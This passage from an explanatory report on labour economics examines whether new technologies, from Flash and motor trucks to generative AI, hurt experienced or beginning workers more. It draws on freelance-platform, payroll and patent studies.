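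Flash developers' other skills also mattered. Those who also listed HTML5, the technology that largely replaced Flash, worked more hours after the announcement than other Flash developers, while those whose listed skills were mostly Adobe products worked fewer. Flash experience raised pay in other work about two-thirds as much as experience in that other work did, though the difference between the two estimates is uncertain.

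Flash developers lost most of their Flash jobs, but Horton and Tambe found a much smaller loss when they counted all of the developers' work. Qiao and colleagues counted only translation jobs, and translators may also have replaced some of their lost jobs with other work. However, a translator probably has fewer related skills to fall back on than a programmer.

### Why pay can rise in a dying occupation

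Hourly pay for Flash work held up because workers value a job for the skills it teaches as well as its pay, and a skill with no future is worth less to learn. In Horton and Tambe's model, people work for two periods and are less productive in the first, while they learn. In an invented example, a beginner produces 80 percent as much as an experienced worker, the full rate outside Flash is 50 an hour, and everyone expects Flash to disappear after one more period.

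| Choice | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner chooses another skill | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Beginner chooses Flash at the old rate | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Beginner chooses Flash at a higher rate | 50 | 40 | 90 |

A beginner who chooses Flash has to start again in the second period. To make up for this, Flash work must pay her 50 at the start, which requires a full rate of 62.50. If demand falls only a little, clients still need some beginners, so the rate rises by a quarter. An experienced Flash developer earns the full 62.50 without giving anything up, since she has already learned the skill.

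If demand falls so far that clients need no beginners, the rate drops to 40, which is what an experienced developer could earn by starting again in another skill. She would leave if Flash paid less. The same developer can therefore gain from a small fall in demand and lose from a large one. In the model, a person in her last period never recovers the cost of switching, while a beginner avoids it by choosing another skill from the start.

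The theory doesn't easily explain why the oldest developers lost pay, since they should have earned the higher rate. However, Horton and Tambe measured pay for all kinds of work, not only Flash. As Flash jobs became scarce, especially after Google's Android phones also dropped Flash, older developers had to look for other work too, and more of their experience was worth less there. Younger developers were already asking for more money to work on Flash than on other projects, while the oldest asked for about the same on both.

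Older workers can still have an advantage in an old technology. Horton and Tambe (2025) suggest in the published version of *The death of a technical skill* that employers match them with legacy systems, because someone near the end of a career has less reason to care whether a skill will be useful in ten years. Agrawal, Kim and Tambe (2026), in *From Mainframes to Machine Learning*, find that skill gaps are large when firms first adopt a technology, shrink as people learn it, and grow again once it is old. A veteran who still works with an old system after others have left may then be hard to replace, if employers still need that system.

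### Teamsters before the motor truck

Cavounidis and colleagues call the extra pay in a threatened occupation an obsolescence rent. Workers in the Flash model know when demand will end, but in theirs it may collapse in any period, and many workers can't easily change occupation afterwards. Young people want more pay to take the risk. Older people will probably have retired by the time demand collapses, so the higher pay attracts them. The occupation shrinks and its workforce ages before the new technology has taken over much of the work.

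They tested this on teamsters, the men who drove horse-drawn freight wagons in American cities. Americans registered about 10,000 trucks in 1910, just over a million in 1920 and about 3.5 million in 1929. The number of teamsters fell by 17 percent between 1910 and 1920, from about 422,000 to 351,000, and then roughly halved to 178,000 by 1930. The researchers treat 1910 to 1919 as the period when teamsters could see that trucks were coming but had not yet lost most of their work to them.

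In linked census records, men who were 20 in 1910 became teamsters over the next decade at about two-thirds the rate of men who were 20 in 1900. Young men already working as teamsters were also less likely to stay than in the previous decade, while the oldest men were more likely both to enter the occupation and to stay in it. General labourers, a large group with similar backgrounds, showed no such pattern by age.

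The most informative result is that older men who had never been teamsters took up the job, probably for the pay. Vintage human capital can't explain this, because they had no skill in the job to protect. The aging of the occupation is less informative, since any occupation ages when young people stop joining it, and veterans may stay because their skills are worth little elsewhere.

The pay evidence is weaker. It comes from union wage scales for teamsters in five cities, which the researchers compared with wages in building and printing trades that had paid about the same before 1900. By 1919 teamsters' relative pay was about 8 percent higher than in 1913 to 1916, an estimate that is only marginally significant. A year later it had fallen by about 20 percent, to well below where it had started. The First World War might also have raised demand for haulage. Cavounidis and colleagues point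 out that rail freight was roughly flat between 1916 and 1920, apart from a dip in 1919, but that is only an indirect measure of work for horse teams within cities.

When the teamsters' trade collapsed, the jobs they moved to depended partly on their age. Among teamsters who moved to other jobs in the 1920s, 13 percent of those aged 26 to 35 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5 percent of those aged 56 to 65. The older group more often became labourers or farmers. Truck driving drew on the same knowledge of streets and loading, so teamsters' experience was still useful there, but older teamsters were less likely to become truck drivers.

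Cavounidis and colleagues found signs of the same behaviour in 301 modern American occupations, using 2013 forecasts of which ones computers would eliminate. Between 2005 and 2019, an occupation rated certain to disappear grew about 3.5 percent a year more slowly than one rated safe, while its weekly earnings rose about 0.4 percent a year faster. The average age of its workers also rose by almost a year more. Some of the slower growth may have occurred because computers were already doing part of the work. The pattern was weaker but still present among occupations that had been growing before 2013.

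Rising pay is therefore an ambiguous sign. Coders' higher pay on Upwork might reflect harder work, or it might be an obsolescence rent, which arises when fewer people want to learn a trade they expect AI to take over. Records of new coders' age and experience would help distinguish these explanations. If the higher pay is an obsolescence rent, there should be fewer young entrants and more older ones.

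### Retiring instead of retraining

The best historical support for the idea that experienced translators chose to leave comes from research on retirement, where workers lose less by leaving because their careers were about to end anyway.

*Technological Change and the Careers of Older Workers* (Bartel and Sicherman, 1990) argues that the effect of new technology on when older workers retire depends on whether they expected it. Where technology changes steadily and workers train throughout their careers, they have recent skills and may retire later. A sudden acceleration leaves them with a lot to learn and little time to benefit, so they retire sooner. Suppose, for example, that learning a new system costs a worker $10,000 in lost earnings and then raises her pay by $3,000 a year. She needs four years to come out ahead, so she would retrain at 45, but she would lose $1,000 by retraining if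 she planned to retire in three years.

*Technological Change and Retirement Decisions of Older Workers* (1993) tested both predictions by combining rates of technological change and training requirements in 35 industries with a long-running US survey of older men. The data supported both. Men retired earlier in industries where change had unexpectedly sped up, but the study measured technological change by industry, so it can't show which men had to learn a new system.

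In *The Impact of Technological Change on Older Workers*, Friedberg found that older people used computers less mainly because they were close to retirement, rather than because of their age or the time since they left school. This fits the explanation that retraining is less worthwhile with few working years left better than the idea that older people can't learn. Computerization made older workers with limited computer skills more likely to retire, but Maas (2021) reports that the differences began to shrink after 2000 and had gone by the mid-2010s. By then, people reaching retirement had used computers for much of their careers.

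ChatGPT arrived suddenly, as the early-retirement explanation requires. But most freelancers aren't about to retire, and a 35-year-old translator who has completed four hundred jobs has thirty years to recover the cost of retraining. If experienced translators tend to be older, the oldest may have stopped looking for work because they had too little time to recover that cost. The theory doesn't explain why an experienced translator in mid-career would leave before a beginner of the same age, unless the experienced one would earn more elsewhere.

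### Patents and individual earnings

Case studies can mislead because historians and economists tend to choose dramatic ones. *Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest test of whether older and better-paid workers lose more from new technology. It links important American patents to the earnings of people whose work they affected between 1981 and 2016, using about 2.8 million observations, each covering one person in one year.

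They used the language model GPT-4 to label the tasks in official job descriptions as routine or non-routine. Then they measured how closely the text of each patent resembled each set of tasks, using only patents that differed from earlier ones and influenced later ones. They treat patents close to an occupation's routine tasks as labour-saving, since a machine may take over those tasks, and patents close to its non-routine tasks as labour-augmenting, since they give people better tools. For example, an automated payment system for car parks matches the routine tasks of parking attendants, and a system for estimating construction costs matches the non-routine tasks of architects.

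The table shows the effect of moving from the median level of exposure to the 90th percentile.

| | Labour-saving technology | Labour-augmenting technology |
|---|---|---|
| Total pay of everyone in the job, over ten years | −4.6% | +9.1% |
| Earnings of people already in the job, over five years | −2.2 to −2.9% | −1.0 to −1.7% |
| Earnings of new entrants relative to similar incumbents | No clear change | +2.4 to +4.1% |

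When a technology saves labour, workers of all ages lose about the same percentage of their earnings, and so do well-paid and badly paid workers within the same occupation and industry. About half of the average loss comes from the sharp fall in earnings among people who lose their jobs. Greater exposure raises the chance of losing a job within five years by about 1.1 percentage points, from about 17 percent.

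Labour-augmenting technology creates jobs and raises the total pay of an occupation, but workers already in it lose earnings on average. The youngest, aged 25 to 35, lose almost nothing, while those aged 45 to 55 lose about 1.5 percentage points more. Workers who earn less than most of their immediate colleagues are unaffected. The best-paid 5 percent lose 4.6 percent of their earnings, and their chance of losing their job rises by 3.8 percentage points.

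This is the clearest evidence that technology can hurt experienced workers more than others even when it increases demand for their occupation. Kogan and colleagues explain it with vintage human capital. In their model, a new tool slightly reduces everyone's existing skill and also replaces some workers' skill with a new level drawn at random. If a tenth of workers get a new draw, someone whose skill is worth 40 percent more than average expects to lose a tenth of her lead from it, or 4 percent of average pay. An average worker expects no loss from the draw, and a less skilled one expects to gain.

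Reversion to the mean is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers compared workers with others who had similar earnings histories in less exposed jobs. They also got similar results when they ranked people by two years of earnings instead of one. And the best-paid workers did not lose more in jobs exposed to labour-saving technology, as they should have if reversion to the mean were responsible.

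The evidence on new entrants is weaker. The data do not show exactly when people changed occupation, and those who moved into a job with new tools may have been unusually suited to it. To rule out firms inventing in response to the labour market, the researchers also predict exposure from earlier inventions in other fields. The overall loss among workers already in jobs with labour-augmenting technology then becomes statistically uncertain, but the difference between older and younger workers remains.

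The results also depend on how researchers classify technologies. An earlier version, *Technology, Vintage-Specific Human Capital, and Labor Displacement*, used a single measure for the two kinds of technology and found that workers at both the bottom and the top of the pay scale lost. When the researchers measured the two kinds separately, low-paid workers no longer lost more than their colleagues from labour-saving technology. A study of AI could mix different effects in the same way if it combined translation, where the program often replaces the translator, with programming, where it often helps the programmer.

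They found that workers whose earnings had risen quickly were no more likely to face labour-saving patents a few years later. This gives little support to the idea that high pay usually attracts the machines that replace people, the pattern Allen describes for weavers. They also found that innovation raises earnings for others in the same industry. An increase of one standard deviation in an industry's overall exposure was associated with about 2.5 percent higher earnings over five years, not counting the direct losses. This gain can make up for a small direct loss, but probably not for losing a job.

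### When do newcomers lose more?

Studies of robots and other automation in European firms differ on who loses. Among those that Kogan and colleagues review, the studies by Humlum and by Bessen and colleagues found losses for production workers, especially older ones. Dauth and colleagues found that automation raised the earnings of people who already had jobs and lowered those of new entrants. According to Cavounidis and colleagues, the losses that Bessen and colleagues found among workers over 50 came mostly from being out of work.

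| Episode | Who lost more | How |
|---|---|---|
| Power looms | Hand-loom weavers as a trade | Lower earnings |
| Mechanical telephone switches | Women already working as operators | Lower-paid jobs, or no job |
| The end of Flash | The oldest developers and the most specialized | Fewer hours, and lower pay for the oldest |
| Motor trucks | Teamsters still in the trade after 1919 | Lower pay, then fewer jobs |
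| Unexpected technological change | Men close to retirement | Earlier retirement |
| Labour-saving patents | All ages and pay levels about equally | Lower earnings, often after losing a job |
| Labour-augmenting patents | Older and better-paid incumbents | Lower earnings and more job loss |
| Robots and automation in Europe | Older production workers in two studies, entrants in another | Lower earnings, or no job |

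Existing workers lose more when much of their pay depends on skills that the technology makes obsolete, while newcomers can learn the new technology or choose another occupation before they have invested in the old one. This was the case for operators, Flash developers and workers affected by labour-augmenting patents. Newcomers lose more when employers keep existing staff and save money by hiring less, and there aren't enough good jobs elsewhere. Kogan and colleagues suggest that labour market institutions may explain why some European results differ from American ones. Rules or customs that protect existing staff would push losses onto people who haven't yet been hired.

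Low entry into an occupation doesn't always mean that newcomers were harmed. Young men who avoided becoming teamsters and young programmers who never learned Flash probably made sensible decisions. The next generation of women lost the chance to be telephone operators, but their overall employment didn't fall. Counting only the beginners who remain in a declining occupation would miss those who went into better work.

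Freelancers resemble the first group more than the second. A client has no obligation to keep hiring an experienced translator, and a beginner has less to lose by leaving translation. But if ChatGPT mostly replaces translators instead of giving them a better tool, the patent evidence suggests that experienced and inexperienced translators should lose similar percentages. Qiao and colleagues' estimates don't rule out similar losses.

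Most of these earlier changes also affected one occupation at a time. Women who would have become operators found clerical work, and Flash developers turned to other kinds of programming. AI affects clerical work and programming as well as translation, so beginners who avoid one threatened occupation may find fewer openings in the others too.

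## Why do payroll studies find young workers losing more?

Economists who study employees rather than freelancers have mostly found that beginners lose more. The usual explanation rests on the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge, which Davis applies to AI. A junior lawyer summarizes cases and a junior programmer fixes small bugs, and AI can now do much of this work. A senior lawyer also knows which arguments a particular judge dislikes and when a client is hiding something, and nobody has written that down for AI to learn. If this explanation is right, employers will hire fewer beginners and keep their experienced staff.

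### Employees aged 22 to 25

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed firms that stayed in ADP's records from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and compared employment by age within each group.

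Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two occupation groups most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations, up from a 15 percent shortfall in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Among those aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent.

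The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more of them. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in exposed occupations as in others.

The kind of AI use also mattered. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes estimates of how often people hand a task over to Claude and how often they work on it together. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less where handing over was one standard deviation more common, while employment of people over 50 hardly differed. Employment of people aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points more where working together was more common. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider this their most direct evidence that AI replaces young workers and helps experienced ones.

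### Could something other than AI explain the gap?

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and firms usually hire less when borrowing is expensive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely changed, from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. But they measured sensitivity from interest-rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that make goods, so the adjustment may miss the effect on software companies and offices. Stronger evidence against the interest-rate explanation is that the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

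Another objection is that exposed jobs had deteriorated before ChatGPT appeared, as Frank and colleagues found. In the ADP data, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed early in the pandemic, and has since fallen by about 30. A return to normal could explain the first 13 points of that fall, but not the 17 points that came after relative employment reached its pre-pandemic level in late 2022.

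Education is a more serious problem. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt young graduates would look like an effect of AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. In a second sample, which includes firms that joined ADP's records as late as 2021, the adjustment cuts the gap from 19 points to 6, which could be due to chance. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the adjustment may remove part of AI's effect, since formal schooling teaches the codified knowledge that AI reproduces, and they treat the adjusted and unadjusted estimates as the ends of a range. But the pandemic also disrupted these graduates' education, so the lower figure could be right.

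Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work explains much of the loss, because it makes beginners harder to train. In the ADP data, adjusting for remote work narrows the gap only from 18 to 15 points. The two studies use different data, and neither can establish what caused the decline.

The gap may also be this large only among ADP's clients, which tend to be larger firms. From 2022 to 2024, it was about 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in the American Community Survey, a government survey. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of 23 and 21 points. The results differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others. The evidence that young people have lost ground is therefore strongest for ordinary private-sector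 office work.

### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. For their May 2026 revision, they used LinkedIn profiles of about 66 million workers at 281,111 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised by March 2025 for someone to build generative AI into its work. Only 10,433 firms had, but they were large and accounted for 16 percent of employment in the data.

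Until 2022, junior employment followed the same trend at adopting firms and other firms. From early 2023 it fell at adopting firms relative to other firms, and the gap reached about 9 percent after six quarters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopting firms since 2015 and continued to do so. As in the ADP data, junior employment fell because hiring slowed, and fewer juniors left adopting firms than before.

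This design deals better with interest rates because it compares juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, so a shock to the whole firm cancels out. A rate rise could still matter if adopting firms responded by cutting juniors first. Hosseini and Lichtinger tested this using earlier surprise changes in interest rates and found no sign that juniors at adopting firms were more sensitive to them.

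The timing is harder to explain. Junior employment began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when few firms had advertised for AI staff, and the monthly number of new adopters peaked that year in August. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to do soon, and note that the decline could be temporary if firms expected too much. They also measured each firm's employment from the date of its first advertisement for AI staff. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after that date and was down 8 percent after eight quarters. This is better evidence that adoption had an effect, though an advertisement is a rough guide to when a firm started using AI.

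### How can AI help juniors and still cost them jobs?

Experiments found that AI helps beginners most, yet firms want fewer of them. Hosseini and Lichtinger explain this with a model in which juniors and seniors do different tasks. In the model, AI affects the demand for juniors in three ways. As an invented example, suppose a firm needs 100 hours of junior work a week.

| Change | Junior hours needed |
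|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 |
| AI takes over 30 hours of routine tasks | 70 |
| AI makes juniors 25 percent faster at the rest | 56 |
| Juniors take over 10 hours of easier senior work | 66 |

Every junior is now more productive, but the firm needs a third fewer of them. The experiments could measure only the gain in speed, because everyone in them had a fixed task and stayed employed. Like the model, the example assumes that the firm's output stays the same. If AI lowered the firm's prices enough for it to sell 50% more, the firm would need 99 hours of junior work, almost as many as before.

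The job advertisements support part of this account. At adopting firms, tasks that AI can do disappeared faster than other tasks from advertisements for juniors, but not from advertisements for seniors. The estimate for juniors alone is only marginally significant. Juniors showed little sign of taking over senior tasks, which is the only change in the model that would create work for them.

### Denmark and Sweden

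Not every study of employees finds losses. Humlum and Vestergaard asked Danish workers whether they used generative AI and linked the answers to employers' records. Hosseini and Lichtinger report that the study found no effect on earnings or hours, even though workers had adopted the tools quickly. This is good evidence that AI had not yet had much effect on people with jobs, but weaker evidence about graduates who didn't find jobs, because someone without a job can't report using AI at work.

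A Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues found that, after ChatGPT's release, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 5.5 percent in highly exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones at the same employers, while employment of people over 50 rose slightly. The pattern matches the American one, but the loss among young workers is much smaller.

### Pay and the experience premium

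Atkinson and Yamco (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* that employment fell more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, but only among younger workers. The effect on the whole economy is small. They calculate that even if every lost job had left someone unemployed, the American unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points.

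Davis also looked at pay. According to *The New AI Reality* in The Dallas Express, total American employment has grown by about 2.5 percent since ChatGPT's release. Employment in the tenth of sectors most exposed to AI has fallen, but wages there have kept rising. Davis concludes that AI is replacing some workers and helping others. Munis (2026), in *Gen Zers are paying the price for lack of experience*, describes the research as good news for older workers, at least for now.

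But rising average pay doesn't show that anyone got a raise, because the average also rises when firms hire fewer low-paid juniors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues avoided this problem by looking separately at people who stayed with the same firm and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Among new hires, starting pay rose a little faster in exposed jobs for older people but not for young ones. If AI makes experience more valuable, the pay gap between experienced and inexperienced workers should grow, and only the result for new hires fits that prediction. Both differences are small, and the data leave out bonuses and shares, which can be a large part of pay in exposed occupations.

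A study of Beijing suggests that AI has reduced the pay of skilled people. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing*, analysed about 5 million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They estimated how exposed the jobs in each neighbourhood were to AI and compared neighbourhoods before and after ChatGPT's release. Wages fell by about 14 percent, relative to other neighbourhoods, where exposure in 2018 was one standard deviation higher. This estimate allows for the government's crackdown on technology firms, the pandemic and the property slump. The pay advantage for education was also smaller where exposure was higher.

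The causal claim is less secure than the estimate suggests. Wages in the most exposed neighbourhoods peaked in 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and by 2024 the estimated effect had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant. The data also cover advertised wages by neighbourhood and don't follow individual workers.

He and colleagues measured years of schooling, so their result concerns the skill premium, not the experience premium, and doesn't contradict the payroll studies. If AI reproduces what universities teach, degrees should lose value while experience keeps its value. New graduates would then lose most.

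### Novices and veterans on a freelance platform

Beginners have lost ground in some freelance work too. Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Winners and losers of generative AI*, analysed more than 3 million job posts on a large freelance platform between January 2021 and September 2023. They divided the posts into 116 kinds of work and, with help from a language model, sorted these into three groups:

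- replaceable work, such as most translation, where someone without expertise could get similar quality from a language model
- complementary work, such as web development, where only an expert could use a language model without a serious loss of quality, but would finish in half the time or less
- unaffected work, such as graphic design, where a language model of late 2022 gave little help

Posts for replaceable work fell by 24 percent relative to posts for unaffected work after ChatGPT's release. Posts for complementary work showed no clear change overall.

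Clients on this platform state whether they want a novice, an intermediate freelancer or a veteran. The table shows the change in the number of posts after the release, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Client asked for | Unaffected work | Complementary work | Replaceable work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +34% | +14% | +11% |
| Intermediate | +14% | +11% | −14% |
| Veteran | +19% | +14% | −12% |

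In complementary work, demand for novices was 15 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in unaffected work, a statistically significant shortfall. The shortfall for veterans was only 4 percent and could be chance. In heise online's *Artificial intelligence creates jobs for freelancers*, co-author Maria del Rio-Chanona says that demand for complementary skills is shifting towards more specialized knowledge. But veterans made no measurable gain. Posts for novices and veterans in complementary work both grew by 14 percent. Novices fell short only because demand for them grew so quickly in unaffected work.

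In replaceable work, the shortfall was 17 percent for novices and 26 percent for veterans. Teutloff and colleagues regard these losses as roughly similar because the difference is well within the margin of error. The estimates still lean towards larger losses for veterans, as Qiao and colleagues found for translators, while those for complementary work lean the other way. A single platform therefore shows signs of both patterns, so the disagreement about who loses is not simply between platforms and firms. The evidence on novices is thin, though, because only about a tenth of posts were for novices.

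### Beginners missing from the freelance data

Payroll studies count everyone a firm employs, so the number of young workers falls when graduates can't find jobs. The two original freelance studies follow people who already had a work record, so they leave out a beginner who joined a platform in 2023 and never found work.

If this explains the disagreement, young people who already have jobs should be doing about as well as older employees, and freelancers who joined after ChatGPT's release should be doing worse than veterans. The ADP data support the first prediction, since young people in exposed jobs became less likely to leave and their base pay did not fall behind that of older colleagues. The Danish result fits too. Nobody has tested the second prediction by following freelancers who joined after the release, though the steep fall in entry-level posts on Upwork suggests it may be true.

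The missing beginners could therefore explain why payroll studies find larger losses among the young, but not why experienced translators lost more than less experienced ones, since both groups had joined before the release.

### Firms stop hiring before they dismiss people

A firm that needs less work usually cuts hiring before it dismisses anyone, while a freelancer's client just doesn't order another translation. Slower hiring alone could produce an age gap in payroll data. Suppose a firm employs ten people of every age from 22 to 60. Each year it hires ten 22-year-olds to replace the ten people who retire, and nobody else leaves. AI then reduces the work at every level, and the firm starts hiring only eight people a year. Four years later it has 32 employees aged 22 to 25 instead of 40, a fall of a fifth, and as many older employees as before. A payroll study would find lower employment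 among young workers and no change among experienced ones, even though AI had not made experience more valuable.

The gap should then spread to older age groups as the smaller intakes age. This may already be visible in the ADP data. Among workers aged 26 to 30, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations is about 5 points in the main sample, which could be chance, and 7 points in the second sample, which is statistically significant. Watching this group over the next few years would be a good test.

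Critics use the same reasoning to argue that a general hiring slowdown, rather than AI, could explain the gap. Hiring has slowed across the American economy. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a slowdown from any cause would hurt young people in those jobs more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap also appears in occupations with few graduates and, in a smaller sample, among people aged 18 to 21.

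Freelance contracts are easy to end, so veterans should lose work as readily as beginners. Teutloff and colleagues' results for work that AI can replace fit this prediction. They also found that losses in this work were largest for jobs of three weeks or less, where job posts fell by 25 percent relative to unaffected work. For jobs of 18 to 52 weeks, the estimated fall was 6 percent and could be due to chance. Long contracts seem to have given some protection, although the longer jobs may also have been harder for AI to do.

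Sweden fits this explanation less well. Swedish law generally protects the longest-serving employees when a firm cuts jobs, so young people there should have lost more than young Americans, but they seem to have lost less. Differences in method or in how quickly firms adopted AI could explain that, but no study has compared countries in a way that isolates the effect of employment protection.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

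If AI replaces only codified knowledge, experienced people should lose wherever their experience could be written down. This may be true of much freelance work, because a client has to describe the job to a stranger in a short post and can often give a chatbot the same description. An employee with ten years at a firm knows its customers, its past mistakes and whom to ask, and a chatbot has no record of most of that.

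Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by scoring occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, while mid-career and senior workers' employment grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge. Only the result for tacit knowledge holds after adjusting for education. This is unsurprising, because the codified knowledge score is based mainly on the education a job requires. The tacit knowledge score relies on required experience and on-the-job training, so the test largely shows that experienced workers did better in jobs that demand experience.

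Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, analyzed about 19,000 work tasks and found that better-paid occupations rely more on tacit knowledge. He considers this consistent with AI hurting junior workers more. But the evidence is limited because a language model rated the tasks, and because higher pay in an occupation doesn't show that its experienced workers are the ones with the tacit knowledge.

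No freelance study has measured tacit knowledge directly. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell by 59 percent for "about us" pages and 52 percent for property descriptions, but did not fall significantly for fiction, editing or video scripts. Demand for work that calls for judgment seems to have fallen less, so experienced freelancers who specialize in it probably fared better too. Checking this would require comparing experienced and inexperienced freelancers within each kind of writing.

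### What counts as experience?

The studies also define experience differently, and the same person can fall on either side of the line.

| Study | Who counts as experienced | Who lost more |
|---|---|---|
| Qiao and colleagues | Translators with more past jobs than the median | The experienced, as measured in logarithms |
| Hui and colleagues | Six measures, including past jobs, income and ratings | The more successful, by most measures except past jobs |
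| Teutloff and colleagues | Freelancers for whom clients asked by level | Novices in complementary work, with no clear difference in replaceable work |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Employees over 25 | People aged 22 to 25 |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Employees in jobs above the junior level | Juniors |

The studies define experience differently. A 24-year-old who has done two hundred translations is experienced in Qiao and colleagues' study but a beginner in the ADP data, which groups workers by age. A 45-year-old lawyer who took up freelance translation in October 2022 would be a beginner in the first and experienced in the second. Hosseini and Lichtinger's measure combines age and work history, because the company that supplied their data assigns each job a level based on the job title and the worker's career history and age.

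If the studies disagree because they define experience differently, the disagreement should disappear when they use the same definition. No study of freelancers since ChatGPT's release has compared them by both age and past jobs. Horton and Tambe compared Flash developers by age and found that the oldest lost the most, which suggests that measuring age instead of past jobs would not reverse the freelance result. But Flash was a single skill that became obsolete, and AI may affect older freelancers differently.

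Teutloff and colleagues used a measure similar to that of Hui and colleagues, based on the level of skill that clients asked for. Their results for writing are compatible, since Hui and colleagues found somewhat larger losses among writers who had worked for more demanding clients. But on Teutloff and colleagues' platform, the measure gave a different result for work that complements AI, so definitions can't be the whole explanation.

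### Who uses the AI?

In a firm, the person who uses AI instead of asking a junior is often a senior colleague, and the firm still needs her because she can tell whether the output is right. On a freelance platform, the client may use AI himself, and if he is satisfied with the result, he doesn't need a freelancer, however experienced.

This explanation predicts that beginners lose most in work where only an expert can use AI well, and that workers at every level lose where anyone can use it well. Teutloff and colleagues used this distinction to divide work into complementary and replaceable, and their results mostly fit the prediction. Novices fell behind in complementary work, while demand fell short at all three experience levels in replaceable work. This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because it comes from one platform with one measure of experience. But they judged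 who could use AI and did not observe who used it.

Another suggested reason for the novices' shortfall is that firms gave AI to their own junior employees, who then did work that would have gone to novice freelancers. If this were common, firms that adopted AI should have kept hiring juniors, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found that they hired fewer.

The explanation based on who uses AI doesn't fully fit the ADP data. In occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to AI, employment should fall for everyone, but only young workers' employment fell much. Firms' reluctance to dismiss staff could explain this. If so, experienced employees are protected both by that reluctance and by the need for an expert to check AI's output. Experienced freelancers have only the second protection, and only in work where clients care about mistakes they can't see.

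The first kind weakens as AI improves. A firm that trusts AI to both draft and check contracts needs fewer senior lawyers too. Layoffs would be an early sign of this, and Hyman and colleagues have found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs in California. The ADP data still show no comparable loss among experienced employees up to June 2026.
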